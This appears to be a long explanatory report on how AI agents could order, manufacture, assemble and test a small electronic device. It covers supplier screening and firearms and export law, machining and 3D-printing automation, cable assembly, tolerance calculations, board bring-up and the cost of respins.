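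Circuit board makers have less to look for, because a board rarely resembles a weapon. PCBONLINE's *Terms of Service* require the customer to guarantee that the files and the order contain no weapons, a term they define broadly. CircuitHub's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2019) prohibits using its assembly service illegally or in an "unprofessional or unethical manner". These rules give the companies grounds to cancel an order, but enforcing them depends on the customer's honesty or on somebody noticing a problem.

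JLCPCB and PCBWay also manufacture in China, where the gun law covers every company and individual, so neither may make guns or imitation guns without permission. SendCutSend's guide for AI agents gives detailed limits for holes and bends but doesn't list prohibited items. An agent that reads only the guide could prepare an order that meets those limits but is for something the company won't make. It should also read the terms of sale before it uploads anything that might be restricted.

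### How the law treats guns, gun parts and their files

Firearms are the easiest prohibited items to define, but their individual parts are still hard to judge. An American doesn't need a federal licence to make an ordinary gun for personal use, as FacFox notes, but a business needs one to make guns for sale. Federal law treats one component, the frame or receiver, as the firearm, and manufacturers must put a serial number on it. Most other parts of an ordinary gun, such as grips, have no such status.

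DeWys, the owner of a printing company in the United States, looked for plastic 3D-printing businesses with an active federal firearms licence, found none and obtained a licence. According to *Professional 3D Printed Guns and the New Frontier*, most of the parts that gun companies then wanted from the business were ones the federal government doesn't regulate. A bureau that refuses all gun-related work therefore turns away a lot of lawful work, though this may still be sensible if it can't tell regulated parts from unregulated ones.

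Unfinished parts are even harder to screen. ATF, the federal agency that regulates firearms, doesn't treat an unformed block of metal as a frame or receiver. The law starts to apply somewhere between the block and the finished part, and to decide where, the agency may consider the drilling guides, tools, instructions and advertising that come with the item. Two identical pieces of metal can therefore have a different legal status because of what the seller supplies with them. A manufacturer that receives only a STEP file doesn't see those accompanying materials.

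The EAR normally don't control published information, but they make an exception for some files that can be used to make guns. Anyone posting a CAD file online needs a licence first if software can turn the file, with little or no further work, into machine instructions for making a frame, a receiver or a complete firearm. The Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* explains that the rule covers files for computer-controlled machine tools as well as 3D printers. A court order kept such files under the ITAR until May 2021. Anyone unsure about a file can ask BIS for an official classification.

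Export controls on guns have since become looser. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its licensing rules for firearms, and *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (BIS, 2025) reversed nearly all of those changes. Most exports still need authorization, and the restrictions on dangerous users and uses remain. In July 2026 the government also moved certain silencers from the ITAR to the EAR, in a rule that took full effect on 20 November. Exporters can now send silencers made only for shotguns to certain allied countries without a licence. Silencers that also fit rifles or pistols face stricter controls, so a manufacturer may have to know which guns a silencer fits to classify it.

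Export rules don't determine what a workshop in Ohio may make for a customer in Ohio. According to the Federal Register, the silencer rule doesn't limit anyone's ability to acquire a silencer inside the United States, because BIS doesn't regulate domestic sales. Separate federal law on making and registering silencers does apply, as do state laws. A manufacturer that screened only for export problems could miss an order that was illegal under domestic law.

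### Printers that would refuse to print guns

Some American states have considered requiring a check in the printer itself. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed that 3D printers sold in the state should have technology to block the printing of guns. That year, legislators in Washington State and California introduced bills with the same aim. These proposals focus on printers, so they would affect an online bureau mainly through the machines it buys.

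Such software has to recognise a gun part from its shape, and it will sometimes be wrong. FacFox gives no error rates for its checks. Midlands3D, a British bureau that refuses anything it believes to be related to guns, says in *Our Policy on 3D Printing Firearms* that it is increasingly hard to be sure it never prints a weapon part by accident. It also thinks newer materials can make even costume pieces work as weapons, so a part's appearance is a poorer guide to what it can do.

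False alarms are a problem even for very accurate screening software, because nearly all orders are legitimate. Suppose a service receives 21 million orders a year, as JLC did in 2025, and 210 of them, or one in 100,000, are for prohibited gun parts. If the software flagged 99 per cent of those orders and 1 per cent of the rest, it would catch 208 prohibited orders and raise about 210,000 false alarms. Only about one alert in a thousand would be correct.

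A large manufacturer could manage the workload. It would get about 576 alerts a day, which six people could review in an eight-hour shift at five minutes per alert. The reviews would add even less work if engineers were already opening the files to see whether the factory could make the parts.

A home printer has no human reviewer. At the same rates, it would either block about a thousand legitimate prints for every gun part it stopped or let its owner override the block, which would defeat the purpose. It also has less information than a bureau, because it receives the shape but no order history or delivery address. Shape recognition is therefore more likely to be useful at a bureau with human reviewers than in a home printer.

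### Judging a part without its context

Software can learn to recognise guns by their known shapes, but most other dangerous products have few distinctive parts. A bracket with the same holes may hold a camera, a pump or part of a weapon. The contract can also limit what the manufacturer sees. Xometry Europe's terms cover individual parts, defined as elements that can't sensibly be divided into smaller ones. The customer may have good commercial reasons for buying the other parts elsewhere, as the owner of the storeroom sensor would, and then no supplier sees the whole device.

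Circuit board orders include more information, because the bill of materials names every component. A radio chip or a motor driver indicates part of what the board does. But the same processor can log temperatures or control a machine, depending on its firmware. The customer may load that firmware after delivery, so the factory can inspect every component and still not know what the finished device will do.

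Researchers on weapons proliferation, including some at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and King's College London, have studied a version of this problem in metal 3D printing. Export controls were developed around goods that customs officers can inspect, such as a specialised machine or a finished component. If a company abroad can receive a file and print the component itself, nothing recognisable has to cross the border. The researchers also give reasons not to exaggerate the danger. A demanding metal part needs suitable powder, the right machine settings, heat treatment and testing, and the file doesn't contain all the skill needed to make it.

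Those requirements also help a manufacturer judge an order. A plain steel bracket with loose tolerances could be for almost anything, but the same bracket in an expensive heat-resistant alloy, with tolerances of a hundredth of a millimetre, has far fewer plausible uses. Quantity matters too, since one piece suggests a prototype and five hundred suggest a product. The customer's history also helps. An order from a laboratory that has bought vacuum fittings every month for six years is easier to understand than a new account's first order for a single unexplained part.

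Clues that prove nothing individually can still be useful together. Statisticians express this with odds:

odds after a clue = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the clue is among prohibited orders than among innocent ones. In the gun example, the odds that an alert was right were about 1 to 1,000. If the material, quantity and customer history together formed a pattern 50 times as common among prohibited orders, the odds would rise to 1 to 20. An engineer would then question about 20 innocent customers for each prohibited order, which is manageable.

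This calculation assumes that the other clues are independent of the shape and that the manufacturer knows the ratio, and both assumptions are doubtful. To estimate the ratio, a manufacturer needs confirmed examples of prohibited orders, and outside firearms it may have almost none. It also has little history for new customers, who are common in a business built on small orders. The clues are therefore better for choosing which customers to question than for rejecting orders automatically.

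Companies that make DNA to order have an easier version of the same task. Many of them compare each requested sequence with databases of genes from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and also check the customer. Comparing sequences works because a gene's function depends largely on its sequence, and biologists have already catalogued many of the dangerous ones. The company can then look more closely at orders that match, though a match doesn't prove bad intent, since vaccine researchers order such genes too. No comparable catalogue could cover brackets, tubes and circuit boards, because small changes in shape often leave a part's function intact, and most parts that a weapon needs are also used in harmless products.

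## Making the parts and assembling the device

After the checks, the storeroom sensor's files go to at least three workplaces: a board factory, a sheet-metal shop and a cable maker. Machines do most of the cutting, drilling and soldering there, with varying amounts of help from workers. Some steps are automatic, meaning a machine finishes one job and starts the next without a worker. Many more are machine-tended, meaning a worker loads the material, sets up the machine or takes out the part, and the rest are manual.

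The table shows the usual arrangement for an order of a few sensors. Most of the manual work comes at the end, when somebody has to join parts from different suppliers.

| Item | Step | Usual method for a small order |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Fitting the design onto a shared panel | Automatic |
| Board | Etching, pressing, drilling and plating | Machine-tended |
| Board | Placing and soldering surface-mounted components | Automatic, once workers have loaded the components |
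| Board | Inserting and soldering through-hole components | Manual or machine-tended |
| Case | Cutting the flat blanks | Machine-tended |
| Case | Folding the blanks and pressing in threaded nuts | Machine-tended, with a worker handling each part |
| Cable | Cutting the wire and crimping metal terminals onto it | Machine-tended |
| Cable | Pushing the terminals into a plastic connector | Manual, though machines can do it in large runs |
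| Whole device | Fitting the board, cable and battery into the case | Manual |

### The board and the folded case

After the etching, pressing, drilling and plating described earlier, other machines in the board factory add a protective coating, test the connections with probes and cut the shared panel into separate boards. Workers mostly load panels, move them between machines and replace worn drill bits. Customers whose boards are on the same panel share the cost of this labour.

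Surface-mount assembly needs even less help once it starts. A conveyor carries the boards from one machine to the next, and a camera checks the finished joints. Most of the labour comes beforehand, when workers load reels of components into the placement machine. This is why JLCPCB charges extra for parts it doesn't keep loaded. Altium noted in 2015 that makers of connected devices mostly wanted the same few hundred components, and that assemblers kept many of these in stock to save time.

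Through-hole components are harder to assemble. Machines can solder their legs, but on small orders a worker often has to push the components into their holes first. Designers often use them for large connectors because legs that go through the board hold better than surface solder when somebody pulls on a plug. The jumpers that JLCPCB couldn't match in Adom's run were through-hole components.

A worker handles each piece of the case several times, for example to hold it against the stops of the press for every fold and to press in the nuts, but the total time is short. SendCutSend's sales are about $290,000 a year per employee. If an employee works 2,000 hours a year, a $30 part accounts for about 12 minutes of the company's working time, including that of programmers and office staff.

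### Programming a machine to cut a solid case

If the storeroom were damp, the sensor's owner might prefer a case cut from a block of aluminium, with a groove for a rubber seal. Before a CNC machine can make the case described in the customer's STEP file, somebody has to choose the cutters, the order of the cuts and the sides from which to approach the block. Software then turns these choices into G-code, the list of movements that the machine follows.

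AI can now do much of this programming. *MillBill* (2026) describes an agent that starts from a STEP file, a block and a material. A neural network first identifies features such as holes and pockets. Conventional software then works out which sides of the block to cut from, and checks whether a cutter can reach the bottom of a deep pocket without its holder hitting the metal. A language model revises a standard plan of operations, tools and speeds, which the software converts into G-code. The software simulates the cut, checks for leftover metal and places where a tool has cut too deep, and reports these errors to the model. The system builds the program up to three times and keeps the best version. It takes 16 minutes per part on average.

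The researchers tested MillBill on 100 parts from a public library. In simulation, 97.4 per cent of the surface came out within 0.1 mm of the design. An agent using GPT-6 Astra, which wrote its own geometry code, achieved 94.3 per cent, and one using Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 83 per cent. Both agents might have done better if they had received the simulator's feedback and had more than $2 to spend on each part. MillBill still reached 97 per cent without its language model, so conventional software accounts for most of its performance, as it does in circuit-board routing.

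These percentages measure surface area, so they don't give the share of parts that would be usable. The groove for the seal might take up 2 per cent of the case's surface, so a program could score 98 per cent and still ruin the groove, causing the case to leak.

The simulation also leaves out many problems a machinist faces. It doesn't model the clamps, so it can't show whether the machine can hold the part or whether a tool will hit a clamp. It ignores vibration, wear and the bending of the cutter. The software doesn't check whether a part is too long for a typical machine, as six of the test parts were. It plans screw threads but doesn't simulate them.

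Clamping, or fixturing, takes a lot of work because a cutter can reach only some sides of a block at a time. Of the 100 parts, 90 needed more than one setup, and all the parts together needed 430 setups. Between setups, somebody usually has to turn the part over, clamp it again and measure its position. With only one setup, from above, the share of the surface within tolerance fell to 66.4 per cent.

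Modern Machine Shop's *What It Takes to Be a Top Shop* reports an earlier survey in which the median setup, measured from the last good piece of one run to the first good piece of the next, took 37 minutes at the leading shops and an hour at the others. If the solid case needed four one-hour setups, making a single case would require four hours of setup. Spread over a batch of 50, that would be about five minutes per case. So even if programming cost nothing, a one-off machined part would still need a lot of labour.

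### How long machine shops run without people

Shops can reduce the time machines spend waiting by clamping many parts in advance. At Aerotech Machining in Georgia, two operators run three machines that share 44 pallets (removable work tables) and 400 cutting tools, according to Modern Machine Shop's *Inside the Top Shops Program* (2025). On a system like this, workers can clamp blocks to some pallets while the machines cut parts on others, and the machines change pallets and tools automatically. Midway Swiss Turn in Ohio usually has two machinists for nine machines. The magazine gave both companies awards, so they are probably well ahead of a typical shop.

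The magazine's survey compares "top shops", roughly the best fifth of responding companies, with the rest. The figures below are from *Advancing Means Getting Ahead* (2026), an article by AMT, an American trade association for manufacturing technology.

| 2025 survey | Top shops | Other shops |
|---|---|---|
| Do some machining unattended | 71% | 54% |
| Use robots to load or unload parts | 54% | 27% |
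| Hours a day that machines run | 15 | 8.5 |
| Parts that are right first time | 95% | 90% |

Unattended machining is therefore common, but the shops that do it still have plenty of staff. Gardner Business Media's *2025 MMS Custom Report Sample* (2025), a sample of the report that survey participants receive, appears to show typical shops with 14 to 22 machine tools and 22 to 30 manufacturing employees. That is more than one employee per machine, though some work different shifts or away from the machines.

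Robots that load parts could lengthen the unattended hours. Ryan Kelly, AMT's vice president for technology, says they are still too expensive for many shops and take too long to install, and smaller companies often have nobody to lead the project. Suppliers are trying to make installation easier. American Machinist's *Integrated Automation for Job Shops* (2026) describes a robot loader that is set up from the CNC machine's control panel. Setup still requires an operator, but not a robotics specialist.

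Investors are funding much more ambitious automation. Daws (2026) reported in September, in *CloudNC aims to accelerate AI supply chain machining*, that CloudNC, which sells AI for precision machining, had raised $20 million. A month earlier Hadrian, an American maker of aerospace and defence parts, announced $1.37 billion for new factories and research (Evertiq, *Hadrian raises $1.4 billion to build automated factories in US*, 2026). Its founder, Chris Power, said the money would also pay for technicians and engineers.

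Hadrian's job advertisements describe a good deal of manual work in factories the company calls autonomous. *Factory Technician* lists duties that include cutting metal to size on an automated saw, assembling cutting tools, marking parts with serial numbers and making small corrections by hand. *CNC Machining Technicians & Operators* lists setting up machines, loading tools and fixtures, and inspecting finished parts. Hadrian may well need fewer hours of work per part than an ordinary shop, but the advertisements don't give a figure.

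A coordinate measuring machine inspects a part by touching or scanning it at many points and comparing the results with the design. Shops traditionally used it after cutting, but its role is expanding as they become more automated, according to *Reshaping CMM Metrology for CNC Machining* (Brooks, 2026). The measurements don't determine what to do with a part that is slightly wrong. *AI Agents On the Machine Shop Floor* (Panchal, 2026) recommends using agents for quality paperwork and for spotting trends, while qualified staff decide whether to accept a part and sign it off. The article comes from a company that sells AI services, which might be expected to suggest handing over more. Staff face these decisions regularly, since 5 to 10 per cent of parts in the survey weren't right first time.

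### 3D printers under an agent's control

An agent can control a 3D printer more directly than it can control a machine shop, because the printer needs no clamps or cutters. Kiln, the open-source software whose ordering tools were described earlier, also lets agents prepare a model for printing, start the job, monitor it and recover from some failures. In February 2026, Kiln (2026) reported that two agents had printed drinks coasters on two makes of printer with no human intervention. Coasters are among the easiest things to print because they are flat and need no supports. Somebody must also have supplied the printers with plastic, and somebody or something has to remove each finished coaster before the next print can start.

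Some printers occasionally need a person nearby. Before Kiln can start a print on a Bambu Lab machine, the owner has to switch on two modes and read an access code from the printer's screen. The code changes after a firmware update, and sometimes after a restart, so an agent can lose control of the printer until someone reads out the new code.

Printers also fail fairly often. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers use agentic AI to monitor and correct 3D prints* gives a failure rate of 7 per cent, compared with a modern manufacturing standard of about 0.1 per cent. If a device had three printed parts and each failed independently at the 7 per cent rate, about one set in five would include a failed part.

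Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to reduce these failures with four language-model agents and a supervising agent. One agent photographs the print after each layer and looks for defects. Another examines the printer's settings and works out which to change. Stevenson explains in *CMU Researchers Use AI to Autonomously Manage 3D Printing Workflows* that the system then changes the settings itself, which an operator would normally do by hand.

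This kind of control works only for faults that are visible while there is still time to correct them. In *LLM Agents Step Into The 3D Printer Control Loop*, Stevenson gives several exceptions. Cracks often appear after the part has cooled, the first layers may already have spread too wide, and ripples in the surface usually come from the printer's hardware. The model also sometimes confuses defects that look alike, such as blobs and strings of plastic.

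After printing, somebody has to remove and clean the part. With melted plastic, this means taking it off the plate and breaking away any supports. A resin part needs a solvent wash and then more light to harden fully. At a bureau that prints with powder, workers dig the parts out of a block of loose powder and blast them clean. Robot arms can empty a row of printers, and machines can do some of the washing and blasting, but supports are harder to remove by machine because their shape differs on every part. A customer who wants a smooth or painted finish usually pays for more handwork.

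### What a customer can order already assembled

Suppliers join some of the sensor's parts before shipping them. The board comes with its surface-mounted components attached, and SendCutSend presses threaded nuts into the case. A sheet-metal shop can also weld a case at the corners. These services suit online ordering because one supplier has both pieces, and the file or order form specifies where they join.

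In a box build, parts from several suppliers have to come together in one place. Some electronics assemblers offer this service, but their staff usually price each job by hand. There is no standard upload for the whole job like the one for a bare board. For example, a STEP file can show where the sensor's cable should end up, but not that a worker must plug it in before fastening the board.

A person could assemble the sensor in about ten minutes. They would plug the cable into the board, screw the board to the base and connect the battery. They would then lay the seal in its groove, if the case had one, lower the lid without trapping the cable and tighten the screws.

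Several of these actions are hard to automate. A connector has to go in the right way round, with enough force to click into place but not enough to tear the socket off the board. A rubber seal can stretch or twist, and the fault may be invisible once the lid is on. A battery supplies current as soon as it touches the contacts, so a dropped screw can cause a short circuit. Lithium batteries also fall under special transport rules, so the customer has a reason to buy the battery locally and fit it last.

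A robot with the right gripper and fixtures could do much of this assembly work, but preparing it takes time. Suppose an engineer needs 40 hours to build the fixtures and program the robot, which then saves ten minutes of work per sensor. The owner would have to make 240 sensors to recover those 40 hours, even if the robot were free, so assembling by hand is much cheaper for a batch of five.

### Good parts that don't fit together

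The person assembling the sensor may find that the parts don't fit, even though every supplier did its job properly. Suppose the board has a USB socket for reading out the temperature log, and the socket has to line up with an opening in the wall of the case. Six dimensions determine whether the heights match:

1. the height of the opening above the bottom of the case
2. the thickness of the aluminium floor
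3. the height of the spacers that hold up the board
4. the thickness of the board
5. the height at which the socket sits on its solder
6. the height of the socket's centre above its feet

The first gives the height of the opening, and the other five add up to the height of the socket. In practice each dimension has its own tolerance, but suppose for simplicity that each may be wrong by up to 0.127 mm, the typical cutting tolerance used earlier. In the worst case, all six errors push the opening and the socket apart:

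worst case = 6 × 0.127 mm = 0.76 mm

That is unlikely, because some errors will normally cancel others. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, engineers often combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

root-sum-square = √(6 × 0.127²) mm = 0.31 mm

The mismatch is therefore up to ±0.76 mm in the worst case and about ±0.31 mm by root-sum-square. A clearance of 0.5 mm above and below the socket is well over the root-sum-square figure but doesn't cover the worst case. If each error were equally likely to fall anywhere within its tolerance, the socket and opening would fail to line up in about one sensor in 300. With 0.3 mm of clearance, they would fail to line up in about one in ten, so the root-sum-square figure isn't a safe limit on the mismatch.

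Both failure rates assume that errors vary independently from one sensor to the next, but with an order this small, a shop will probably cut and fold all five cases in one run with the same settings. If the opening is too high in one case, it is probably too high in all of them, so the owner is likely to find that either all five cases fit or none do.

Inspection at the factories wouldn't reveal this mismatch, because neither the sheet-metal shop nor the board maker has the other's parts to check the fit. Each would find its own parts within tolerance. Since both suppliers met their specifications, the customer would probably have to pay for the replacements.

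An agent can do these calculations before ordering and allow 0.8 mm of clearance, which covers the worst case. It needs to identify all six dimensions, including the height of the solder, which doesn't appear in a simple model of the case. A person at a workbench has more ways to cope with an error that the design doesn't allow for. They can file the opening wider or put a thin washer under the board, often without working out which dimension was wrong.

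### Robots and loose wires

The sensor's cable has two wires and a connector at each end. Cars and aircraft use much larger versions called wire harnesses, which are bundles of wires with many branches and connectors. Most of the measured evidence on automating cable assembly comes from the car and aircraft industries. Sundaram (2025) writes in *The Role of Automation & Robotics in Wire Harness Assembly* that machines largely assemble circuit boards, while workers have traditionally routed, bundled and secured the wires of a harness by hand.

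Wires are hard for robots to handle because they change shape when picked up. A person adjusts without thinking, but a robot has to find the end of the wire again. In a project by Nissan and the University of Tennessee, a robot repeatedly inserted a terminal 1.6 mm across into a 1.8 mm opening, which left a gap of 0.1 mm on each side. The task became much harder as the connector filled up and other wires got in the way, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Has the wire harness finally become robot-ready?*.

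Ingo Busche of Audi estimates that companies have automated no more than about 10 per cent of the work in large parts of harness manufacturing and assembly. In Next2OEM, a research project involving Audi, a demonstration line reached about 90 per cent. It isn't clear whether these percentages count steps or hours, and the higher one comes from the project participants' own assessment of that one line.

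The project team achieved this by designing the harness, the process and the machines together. The connectors were easy for a robot to reach, and the wires followed predictable routes. The production line also needed a detailed digital record of each harness. The record for one harness with only 85 items in its bill of materials had about 3.8 million data points and 7.5 million links between them. Someone buying five sensors can't spread this preparation over a large production run, as a car maker can.

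Smaller sections of a harness are easier to automate. Machines can already cut the wires, crimp the terminals, twist wires together and insert the terminals into connectors, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Wire harness manufacturing 2026*, which cites Komax, a company that sells such machines. The sensor's cable is simple enough for these machines to make, if the order is large enough to justify the setup. Flat ribbon cables are harder because their wires are joined side by side, so a robot can't insert the terminals one at a time. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) reports that factories still insert them largely by hand.

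Installing the finished harness in a product is even harder. *Computer vision for non-rigid object assembly automation* (Wang, 2026) divides the job in a car into five steps. Workers warm the harness to make it flexible, move it into the car, untangle its branches, route each branch to its place, and fasten the clips and connectors. Conventional robots could probably handle the first two steps, when the harness is still a tied bundle. After that, a robot has to track the wires as they change shape. Wang found that researchers had proposed many systems for this, but practical installations in factories were still lacking.

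Wang also helped test a vision-guided robot that worked alongside people. The robot reduced their physical discomfort, and they completed the task as successfully as before. But the job took longer and demanded more concentration, and the robot's movements accounted for most of the extra time. Wang concluded that computer vision is currently more useful for helping workers than for replacing them.

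Even plugging in a connector is difficult if its position is uncertain. *AI-based Framework for Robust Model-Based Connector Mating in Robotic Wire Harness Installation* (2025) notes that the harness and its sockets can be several millimetres out of place. A robot can search for the socket by touch or with a camera, but a more reliable search takes longer. The researchers tried their method on five types of connector in a car's centre console, a much more controlled task than assembling an unfamiliar device.

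Aircraft harnesses are closer to on-demand work because factories make many designs in small batches. González Huarte (2025), in *Robot-Assisted Assembly of Wiring Harnesses for Airplanes*, considers fully automating this work infeasible and describes a system of two robots that assist workers. *Simulation tests of wire harness assembly tasks supported by collaborative robots* (2026) also examines a robot that would take over only part of a manual process.

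The sensor has only one cable, which would be far easier for a robot to handle than a car's harness. Comparable measurements for the final assembly of small electronic devices are harder to find. In the harness projects, robots inserted terminals and joined known connectors in places that engineers had prepared for them. No robot in these projects opened parcels from three suppliers and assembled a device it hadn't handled before.

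### Paying factory workers to assemble the device

A remote customer doesn't necessarily need a robot or a helper at home to assemble the device, because factory workers can do it. The sensor's owner, or an agent acting for the owner, could have the case and cable delivered to the company that assembles the board and pay it to finish the device. People have outsourced assembly this way for decades, and an agent can write the emails to arrange it. The customer still needs suitable instructions and a supplier willing to do the work.

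For the sensor, the instructions would have to list every part, including the screws and spacers, and explain the order of the steps, how tight the screws should be, where the cable runs and how to check that the seal is in place. An engineer often discovers what is missing from the instructions by building the first unit. An agent has only the design files, and models were particularly weak at fitting parts together in the CAD tests described earlier, although those models were older. The agent could reduce the risk by ordering one sensor first and asking the factory for a photograph of each stage.

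The supplier may fill some of the gaps. One harness maker told Assembly Magazine that it reviews a customer's drawings on request before working out the cost. Its staff look for changes that would allow more automation or make the harness easier for workers to build. An agent could answer the reviewers' questions, but it might have to ask the owner for details of how the sensor will be used, such as whether the storeroom is damp.

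The second difficulty is finding a company that wants such a small job. Five sensors take less than an hour to assemble, but the supplier's staff also have to read the instructions, prepare a quote, receive the parcels and count the parts. These soft costs made small orders unattractive to machine shops before instant quoting, and they still apply to final assembly. It is also unclear who pays if another supplier's case doesn't fit. Ordering the board and the case from one group, such as JLC, would make that easier to settle. Assemblers prefer larger orders, but these usually involve negotiating with a contract manufacturer.

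Using factory workers also means that somebody sees the whole device. The board maker, the sheet-metal shop and the cable maker each see only their own part, but the worker who does the box build has everything on one bench, including the battery and the instructions. If an order described as a temperature logger contained a motor and no temperature sensor, that worker would be much more likely to notice than any of the three suppliers. But the worker might have only a few minutes per unit and no reason to question the order. An assembly company that wanted its staff to notice such mismatches would have to tell them what the device is for and whom to ask if it looks wrong.

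## Testing, fault-finding and reordering

All five sensors can match their design files exactly and still not work if the files contain a mistake. Somebody has to switch a sensor on, take measurements and find the fault before it makes sense to order another version. AI agents can already plan such tests and often interpret the results, but they need a person, a factory or a specially prepared bench to take the readings. A new board usually takes days or weeks to arrive.

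### Switching on the first board

The first checks happen with the power off. StarFish Medical, which designs medical devices, advises looking for missing components, accidental connections between pads, and diodes or chips facing the wrong way, because even reputable suppliers make such mistakes.

The tester then measures the resistance between ground and each voltage rail, the copper that carries one supply voltage around the board. According to Altium's *Expert Tips Safely Powering Your New PCB First Time*, a reading in the millions of ohms usually means the rail has no fault, while a low reading may mean a short circuit. Some designs connect resistors between a rail and ground, which lowers the reading on a healthy board, so whoever interprets the reading needs the schematic.

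A short circuit could draw a large current from the sensor's battery, so the tester should first power the board from a laboratory supply with a current limit. ByteSnap's *Spotting and Solving Problems* recommends measuring the supply's output before connecting it to the board, because the supply's display may be wrong. A healthy board sometimes draws more current than expected when it first starts, and the tester then has to raise the limit.

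*The Definitive Guide to PCB Bring-Up*, from the circuit-design software company Cadence, recommends checking for hot spots with a thermal camera and switching the board off at once if one appears. The tester then measures the voltage of each power rail and the frequency of the processor's clock. If the firmware expects a 20 kHz clock but the bill of materials specified a 25 kHz one, the board will send serial messages 25 per cent too fast for a computer to read. One wrong component can therefore cut off the text output that an agent would normally use for debugging.

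Next, the tester loads a small program that switches one pin on and off, which shows that the programming cable and the processor work. From then on, an agent on the connected computer can load and run further tests without help. Someone at the bench still has to warm the temperature sensor to check that its reading rises, and measure the board's current in sleep mode, which largely determines battery life. They also have to check that the USB socket lines up with its opening and that the lid closes.

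### Tests that a factory can do

Assembly companies sell several tests that a customer can order along with the boards.

| Test | How it works | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical inspection | Cameras compare the board with a reference | Missing, misplaced or badly soldered parts | Joints hidden under chips |
| X-ray inspection | X-rays show the solder beneath chips | Hidden bridges and gaps in the solder | Faults that don't change the solder's shape |
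| Flying-probe test | Moving needles touch points on the board | Short circuits, broken connections, some wrong component values | Most of what the running device does |
| Functional test | A fixture powers the board through spring-loaded pins and checks its responses | Boards that don't behave as the customer specified | Anything the customer's procedure leaves out |

Optical, X-ray and flying-probe tests check whether a board matches the customer's files, so a correctly built board with a faulty design can pass all three. Factory yields are therefore a poor guide to whether designs work. Alternative Manufacturing, an assembler, announced in May 2025 that its first-pass yield at test had stayed at 98.72 per cent or better for 52 weeks, according to I-Connect007, but first versions of new designs fail far more often than that figure would suggest.

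A functional test can expose a design mistake, but the customer has to supply the firmware, the procedure and the acceptable readings. The test fixture is usually custom-made, so building one for five sensors rarely makes sense. An agent could instead pay the assembler's technician to follow a written power-up procedure and send back photographs and readings.

This should work well while the results are normal. If a 3.3-volt rail measures 1.9 volts, someone has to trace the fault from part to part, and each reading determines what to measure next. The technician would have to stay in contact with the agent, or the board would have to go to someone who can investigate it.

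### How many versions boards and chips need

Several widely repeated figures on respins come from the research firm Lifecycle Insights. Siemens' *Design today, reuse tomorrow* (2026) cites the firm for an average of 2.9 respins before a board reaches volume production, each of which adds about two weeks and more than $28,000 in materials. *Fragmented Feedback Loops* (Weglarz, 2024) cites it for 2.8 respins per project at $46,000 each. The firm's own report, *The 2021 Shift-Left Strategy for Electronics Benchmark Report* (2021), gives an average of 6.2 per project, but that average includes prototypes of systems with several boards.

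Siemens and Altium, which published Weglarz's article, both sell software meant to prevent respins, so they have a reason to choose high figures. In a trade magazine's 2025 survey of board designers, nearly 60 per cent produced between one and five respins a year and 81 per cent reported no recent increase, according to Circuits Assembly's *Among PCB Design, Raises Are Up, Benefits Are Down*. Those figures are per designer, so they don't give the number of respins per board.

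The sensor's costs would be much lower. Adom's assembled charger boards came to about $107 before shipping, and a respin of the sensor's board might cost a similar amount. EMA, which sells circuit-design software, estimates that an industrial respin of a moderately complex, high-speed board costs $10,000 to $50,000. Fabrication, components and assembly make up only a fifth of that, and engineers' time another 30 per cent. An agent could reduce the labour cost, but the boards would take just as long to arrive.

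Waiting for a prototype can cost a large project far more than paying for faster delivery. Someone who had worked with the network-equipment company 3Com told I-Connect007 about a project that cost nearly $2 million a week to run. Getting a prototype board in three days instead of ten would have cost only about $5,000 more, but managers wouldn't pay until someone pointed out how the two costs compared.

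Chips are a more extreme case. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5 per cent of respondents working on chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. The historical figure was about 30 per cent (Semiconductor Engineering, *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*). A new version can cost $5 million to $7 million or more and take up to two months (Hu and Ash, *Chat Debugging*, 2026). The Siemens survey had 320 participants from chip projects, many of them working on processors and AI accelerators, so the 5 per cent figure may be too low for simpler chips.

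### Two weeks for every attempt

The probabilities in this example are illustrative. If each of the sensor's five items, including the firmware, is right first time with probability 0.9, and their faults are independent, the chance that the whole sensor works first time is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

An agent can correct the firmware without ordering anything. Even so, the chance that all four physical items are right is only 0.66.

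Now suppose that a new version of a more difficult board works with probability 0.4, and that ordering, manufacture, shipping and testing take 14 days. If every version has the same chance, the owner needs 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, versions on average:

expected wait = 14 days ÷ 0.4 = 35 days

There is also a 22 per cent chance that the first three versions all fail, which would take 42 days. For comparison, an average of 2.9 respins means an average of 3.9 versions, or a success probability of about 0.26 per version.

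In software, a failed attempt may cost only seconds. If each test takes 30 seconds, 2.5 attempts take 75 seconds, and an agent could make about 40,000 attempts in 14 days. It can therefore afford to guess, test and try again. With hardware, it has to learn much more from each failure. Suppose that a good diagnosis of the first failure raises the chance of success to 0.7 for every later version:

expected wait = 14 days + 0.6 × (14 days ÷ 0.7) = 26 days

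The owner could also order several variants at once. If four variants each work with probability 0.4 and their faults are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87

The expected wait then falls to 16 days. Four orders at the price of Adom's charger boards would cost about $430 before shipping, and many owners would pay that to save more than two weeks.

But variants of one design often share the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the shared part of the circuit has a fault that stops all four from working, and that otherwise each variant works independently with probability 0.8. Each variant still has a 0.4 chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is only 0.50. Parallel orders therefore help most when the variants differ in the part the designer is unsure about, such as the voltage regulator. The case for parallel orders rests on this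 arithmetic, since the respin surveys don't measure how often variants fail together.

### Debugging through someone else's hands

An agent without instruments can ask a person to take readings. Ash and Hu (2026), in *WIP*, studied one engineering student who used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in this way. The model usually solved software problems in one prompt, because the student could paste in an error message and run the corrected code. Hardware problems took many more exchanges because the student had to run each test and report the result.

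In one session the student's computer couldn't connect to a small processor board. GPT-4o first assumed a software fault, then listed other possible causes and put the easiest to test first. After an hour the student gave up, because the remaining tests needed a spare cable or a second computer. A better model might have reached that point sooner, but the tests would still have needed the extra equipment. In long conversations GPT-4o also lost track of the wiring, and the student had to remind it.

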